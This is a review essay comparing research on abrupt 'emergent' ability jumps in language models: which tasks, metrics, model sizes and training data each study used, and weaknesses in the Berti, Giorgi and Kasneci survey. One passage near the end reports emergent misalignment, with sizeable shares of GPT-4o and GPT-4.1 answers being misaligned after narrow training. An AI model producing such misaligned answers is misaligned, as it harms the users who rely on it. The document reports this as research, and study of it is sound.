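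| Zhao and colleagues | How much do runs with different seeds vary? | Addition, counting, grammar, MMLU | Small transformers; Qwen2.5, 0.5B and 1.5B | Width, depth, share of MMLU text | Runs succeed or fail, and the chance of success rises gradually | Cost ruled out hundreds of full pretraining runs† |
| *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* | What changes inside a model when an ability appears? | Repetition, pattern completion, finding a recipient, artificial tasks | Pythia, 14M to 410M | Training step | Abilities wait for attention heads to find the right tokens | Models under 1B; elementary abilities; artificial tasks use only patterns based on position |

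In 2022 Ganguli and colleagues listed their main questions about jumps: how often they occur, on what kinds of task, why, and whether anything signals them in advance. Most of the later papers deal with the causes or the warning signs. Ganguli and colleagues had only an impression of the frequency, that jumps affect a minority of tasks but aren't especially rare. Wei and colleagues later counted jumps on 67 of the 210 BIG-Bench tasks, which is consistent with that impression. But BIG-Bench's contributors had to submit tasks that were too hard for the models of the day, so models were likely to start near chance on many of them. Jumps could be much rarer on the tasks people ordinarily give a model, and none of the twelve papers measures how often they occur there.

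### Tasks that recur and tasks that are missing

Six of the twelve papers use arithmetic, at least six use MMLU and at least five use BIG-Bench, so readers can compare several explanations of the same result. For MMLU, Du and colleagues propose a loss threshold, Wu and Lo propose opposite trends on easy and hard questions, and Zhao and colleagues point to the answer format. Because of this overlap, the papers provide far fewer than twelve independent tests of whether jumps are real.

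The addition tests use numbers of different lengths, so a finding about one test may not hold for the others. The best-known addition curve is for three-digit numbers, while Schaeffer and colleagues used four-digit numbers and Zhao and colleagues used 40-digit numbers.

Ganguli and colleagues also tested film recommendation, a task with obvious commercial value. They gave a model a person's age, gender, occupation and past ratings, and had it predict that person's rating of another film on a scale of 1 to 5. Although the paper is best known for its abrupt curves, the typical error on this task fell smoothly, from 1.06 for the smallest model to 0.94 for the largest. Predicting each film's average rating gives an error of 0.98, and the best specialized system got 0.82. Extending the trend, they estimated that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match that system. They measured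 only the size of the error, though, and the share of exactly right ratings might have followed a different curve.

None of the twelve papers tests models on long, open-ended work, such as a research project, or as agents that take many actions towards a goal. The closest task is writing short programs, which a computer can check in seconds. Long tasks are hard to plot on a scaling curve because small models would fail nearly all of them and every attempt is expensive. Giving partial credit also requires a list of steps, which Barak thinks nobody has for many real tasks.

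Little of the work on agents outside the twelve papers concerns jumps with scale. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Ashery and co-workers (2025) in which up to 200 agents, each run by a language model, met in pairs and tried to choose the same name. The whole group settled on one name without central coordination. This is emergence in the looser sense, and it came from interaction between agents, so it isn't evidence about what larger models can suddenly do.

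In *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, Steele and Katz (2026) asked models to read invented documents and infer a password-like string from facts in different places, such as a relative's name and birth year. In one version, one agent collected facts, a second formed hypotheses and a third produced guesses. LLaMA-3 8B solved 12 of 15 problems this way, compared with 5 of 15 alone.

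They also estimated a threshold for the ability at about 50 billion active parameters (the parameters a model uses for each token). They call this estimate highly speculative, and it is even weaker than that. It rests on three of their own models, with 8, 12 and 13 billion active parameters, plus one figure from earlier work for a 70-billion-parameter model. The S-shaped curve they fitted has four adjustable constants, as many as there are data points, so the fit doesn't test the estimate. Of their own three models, the smallest did best when several agents worked together.

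### What each group had to work with

Some researchers had only the scores of finished models, while others could save hundreds of checkpoints or repeat a training run many times.

| Paper | Largest model | Material | What the researchers could vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 540B | Published results of finished models | Metric, horizontal axis |
| Schaeffer and colleagues, 2023 | 175B | Answers from four GPT-3 sizes, LaMDA's published outputs | Metric, number of questions, answer length |
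| Du and colleagues | 32B | About 200 checkpoints from three runs, 28 smaller finished models | Size, amount of training, metric |
| Hu and colleagues | 2.4B | Two series of their own | Size, training text, number of attempts |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1.5B | 80 to 250 runs per setting | Seed, size, training text |
| *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* | 410M | 154 checkpoints from each of 50 runs | Seed, training step, attention patterns |

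The researchers who had the most control over training, or could examine the network's internals most closely, worked with the smallest models. The largest model in the first row has about 1,300 times as many parameters as the largest in the last row.

The models a group could access limited which hypotheses it could test. Two years before Du and colleagues, Wei and colleagues plotted MMLU scores for Gopher and Chinchilla against perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles. In those finished models, perplexity fell so closely in step with training compute that this graph looked like the one against compute, and nobody could tell which quantity mattered. Du and colleagues later separated the two using checkpoints. Wei and colleagues also left out graphs against the amount of training data, because in many model families every size was trained on the same amount.

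Schaeffer and colleagues faced a similar limit. They could send questions to GPT-3 and rescore its answers, but they couldn't retrain it from another random seed. They complain that science suffers when companies keep models and outputs private. The paper therefore provides good evidence that metrics matter, but hardly any on whether luck in training also contributes to the jumps.

Access to models doesn't explain every choice of evidence. Most of the researchers behind *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* worked at Google or DeepMind, the companies that had built four of the five main model families in the survey, but they chose to collect existing results. Ganguli and colleagues worked at Anthropic and used its models for some experiments, but they took their three examples of jumps from other groups' papers. They also suggested looking inside the network for the cause of such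 jumps, which their colleagues Olsson and Elhage did later that year in their work on induction heads.

### Narrow ranges and missing sizes

A narrow range of model sizes weakens any claim that a pattern will continue in larger models. Berti and colleagues make this criticism of three of the papers. Hu and colleagues stopped at 2.4 billion parameters, well below the sizes at which most of the famous jumps occurred. Snell and colleagues could forecast across only about a fourfold increase in compute. Berti and colleagues say the models in Du and colleagues' paper span two orders of magnitude, which is right if the small finished models are counted, but the three models that crossed the loss threshold differ in size by a factor of only 21.

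Later work has removed part of this limitation. Van Adrichem and colleagues used hints to make forecasts across a thousandfold increase in compute, so results from small models can be informative about much larger ones. However, their method needs worked solutions, and their results don't show that PassUntil or fine-tuning would work across the same increase.

The narrow range matters most for *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. Nobody has yet transplanted attention patterns between checkpoints of a 100-billion-parameter model from the point when it learned to add, and the researchers say it is an open question whether their findings apply to larger models or more sophisticated abilities.

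Having too few model sizes within a family weakens the claim that a change is abrupt. Schaeffer and colleagues list the shortage of large models as one of three causes of apparent jumps, though they had only four sizes of GPT-3 themselves. Du and colleagues largely solved this problem for MMLU by evaluating checkpoints, but the original curves still have gaps. PaLM's score on Word in Context rises somewhere between 62 and 540 billion parameters, and only training more PaLM models between those sizes would show how steeply.

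### Multiple-choice tests and toy tasks

Berti and colleagues point out that Schaeffer and colleagues' 2024 paper covers only multiple-choice tests and that Wu and Lo's relies mainly on them. This restricts both explanations. The 2024 paper attributes much of the difficulty of forecasting to the probabilities of a few listed wrong options, but a model has no such list when it writes out the answer to a sum. Wu and Lo's cancellation requires scores on hard questions to fall below chance, so it can't explain why scores on written arithmetic stay at zero for a long stretch, since they can't go any lower.

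Hu and colleagues have the opposite restriction, because PassUntil works only when guessing never succeeds. To ensure this on the film task, they removed films whose titles are common words, such as "it". Their paper and the 2024 paper therefore share no type of test, so neither paper's results can be used to check the other's conclusions. Later forecasts by Snell and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues covered both types with some success. These forecasts make the restriction less serious for forecasting, but they don't provide an explanation that works for both types.

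Toy tasks let researchers control everything, but the results may depend on which task they choose. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, for example, uses two such tasks. The linear map requires the model to learn which digits to attend to. In the cellular automaton, the model predicts rows of coloured cells and must also work out from earlier rows which rule applies. The researchers kept the network's total width at 128 and divided it among different numbers of attention heads. With 128 very narrow heads, the network learned the linear map quickly but the cellular automaton slowly, probably because such narrow heads can't hold enough information about the rule.

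They also tried MLP-Mixer, a network that replaces attention with a fixed, learned way of combining positions. It learned the linear map about ten times as fast as a transformer but did worse on the cellular automaton. Someone who tested only the linear map might have concluded that transformers are a poor design for learning such patterns. These results weaken the paper's suggestion that larger models gain abilities sooner because they have more attention heads. More heads helped on both tasks when the network also grew wider, but the storage capacity each head needed depended on the task.

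The tests on Pythia are more realistic, but they also have a weakness, because they assume that an ability never disappears once it has appeared. The researchers needed this assumption to find when an ability appeared by binary search, which requires about eight checkpoints instead of 154. They checked it for their own tasks, but it doesn't hold everywhere. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Singh and co-workers in which small transformers acquired in-context learning and then lost it with further training. Researchers who apply the search to other abilities would need to repeat the check.

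### Missing mechanisms and simplified formulas

Du and colleagues showed that scores and pretraining loss move together, but not that lower loss causes the ability. Berti and colleagues suspect that both have a common cause. For example, further training might lower the loss and separately form the attention patterns that an exam question requires. Scores would then follow the loss closely until something changed one without the other, as leaving English out of the training text did in Elhady and colleagues' Basque experiment.

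Gu and colleagues explain the results on invented biographies by limited capacity, and transplanting attention patterns provides direct causal evidence for a few simple tasks. Neither explains the threshold that exams and word problems share, so this limitation still applies to Du and colleagues' best-known result.

Schaeffer and colleagues propose a mechanism that depends on assumptions they know to be false. They treat errors as independent, assume that a model is equally likely to get every token wrong (which they call "empirically false"), and ignore answers that are too long or too short. These simplifications weaken any claim that the formula should fit a particular curve exactly. They matter less for the rescored outputs, where the jump became smooth whether or not the formula was right.

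Hu and colleagues use nearly the same formula and assume that loss falls equally fast on every token of an answer. If some tokens improve more slowly, the formula overestimates the scores of larger models. The false assumption therefore can't explain why success on five tasks grew faster than predicted.

### Unknown training data

Wei and colleagues could not say why the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat larger models on 14 tasks. The possible reasons they mention are that its training text had more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and that it splits numbers into digits. Testing every difference would have taken too much computation. On questions in Persian, beating chance took both PaLM's training text and at least 62 billion parameters. A threshold measured in one model family may therefore reflect that family's data as much as its size, which weakens any claim that a task requires a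 certain number of parameters.

Later researchers largely removed this limitation by using models with known training data. Du and colleagues kept the training text fixed, Gu and colleagues varied its composition, and Snell and colleagues compared two OpenLLaMA series trained on different text. According to Berti and colleagues' summary, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched Pythia's training text for pairs of phrases linking questions to their answers, then checked whether the models gave higher probability to answers whose pairs were more common.

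As model size increased, this correlation rose on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, passing 0.35 at 12 billion parameters, but fell on mathematical word problems and translation. Larger models seem to improve at trivia partly by remembering more of their training text, and at mathematics and translation by relying on it less. The best-known jumps come from models such as PaLM and GPT-3, whose training data outsiders can't search, so nobody outside Google or OpenAI can repeat this analysis on them.

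### The survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci

Berti and colleagues released *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* in 2025 and revised it in 2026. It is the broadest review of the subject, but they describe how they selected papers in two ways that don't quite agree. In the introduction, they say they searched by keyword, followed citations from the founding papers, and favoured studies with mechanistic, statistical or predictive insight over those that only report another jump. In the main section on emergent abilities, they say they took all the papers that Google Scholar returned for "Emergent Abilities" and "Large Language model". They don't give the date of the search or the number of papers they rejected.

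Such a search mostly finds papers that use the phrase "emergent abilities", and a paper that reports smooth improvement may not contain that phrase. The survey is therefore a good guide to explanations of jumps, but it can't show how common jumps are.

Berti and colleagues adopt Krakauer and colleagues' view that an ability is most convincingly emergent when a simple internal mechanism explains it, so they cover research that the metric debate had mostly ignored. For example, Yang and colleagues (2025) found three groups of attention heads that together solve abstract pattern puzzles. The first group replaces words with something like variables, the second continues the pattern in those variables, and the third turns the result back into words. The same structure appeared in models from three families, ranging from 2 to 72 billion parameters.

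Four versions of GPT-2, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, mostly lacked the mechanism and did badly. Berti and colleagues suggest that it appears only beyond a certain scale or amount of training data. Training is the more likely explanation, because the largest GPT-2 is nearly as big as the smallest model that had the mechanism but several years older.

The preference for mechanisms also limits which abilities can be well supported. Researchers can look for mechanisms only in models whose parameters they have, and they find them most easily for simple tasks. So by this standard, copying and pattern puzzles have the best evidence, and there is much less evidence for the dangerous abilities that worry Berti and colleagues.

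They don't apply the standard consistently either. Early in the survey they write that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense, but in the conclusion they say that unpredictability and large performance leaps "underscore the essence of emergent abilities". The chapter on harmful behaviour uses the looser sense, in which size plays no part. Even there, they describe emergent misalignment as fitting Wei and colleagues' definition, because about 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned after the narrow training, compared with about 50% of GPT-4.1's. Both rates are well above zero, so they can't show a flat stretch followed by a jump.

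Berti and colleagues deliberately leave out most work on images and other non-text data, and they cover scaling laws and interpretability only partly. Their chapter on prediction has two less deliberate gaps. It doesn't mention Lourie and colleagues, who found a simple trend on only 39% of the tasks they examined, and it doesn't separate forecasts that researchers registered in advance from tests on models that already existed.

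Developers often store each parameter in fewer bits to save memory, which can cause a model to lose abilities. The survey covers this, but the twelve papers don't. Liu and co-workers (2023) tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters and found that most abilities survived at 4 bits, but scores often fell nearly to chance at 2 bits. Ma and co-workers (2026) reported that a 70-billion-parameter model kept 90% of its MMLU accuracy even at 2 bits, while models under 10 billion lost at least a quarter. Berti and colleagues present both results but don't discuss why models of similar size fared so differently at 2 bits. Different compression methods are one possible reason.

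Some of their summaries also need checking against the original papers. They say that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance with less than a ten-thousandth of its compute and didn't disclose the method, much as Hu and colleagues had written in 2023, but that figure applies to the loss forecast. For HumanEval, OpenAI used up to a thousandth of the compute and published the formula. They also write that scores in Du and colleagues' experiment rose sharply below the loss threshold, but the rise was gradual. They base the case against a pure loss threshold on the smaller Basque models, although the larger pair is better evidence.
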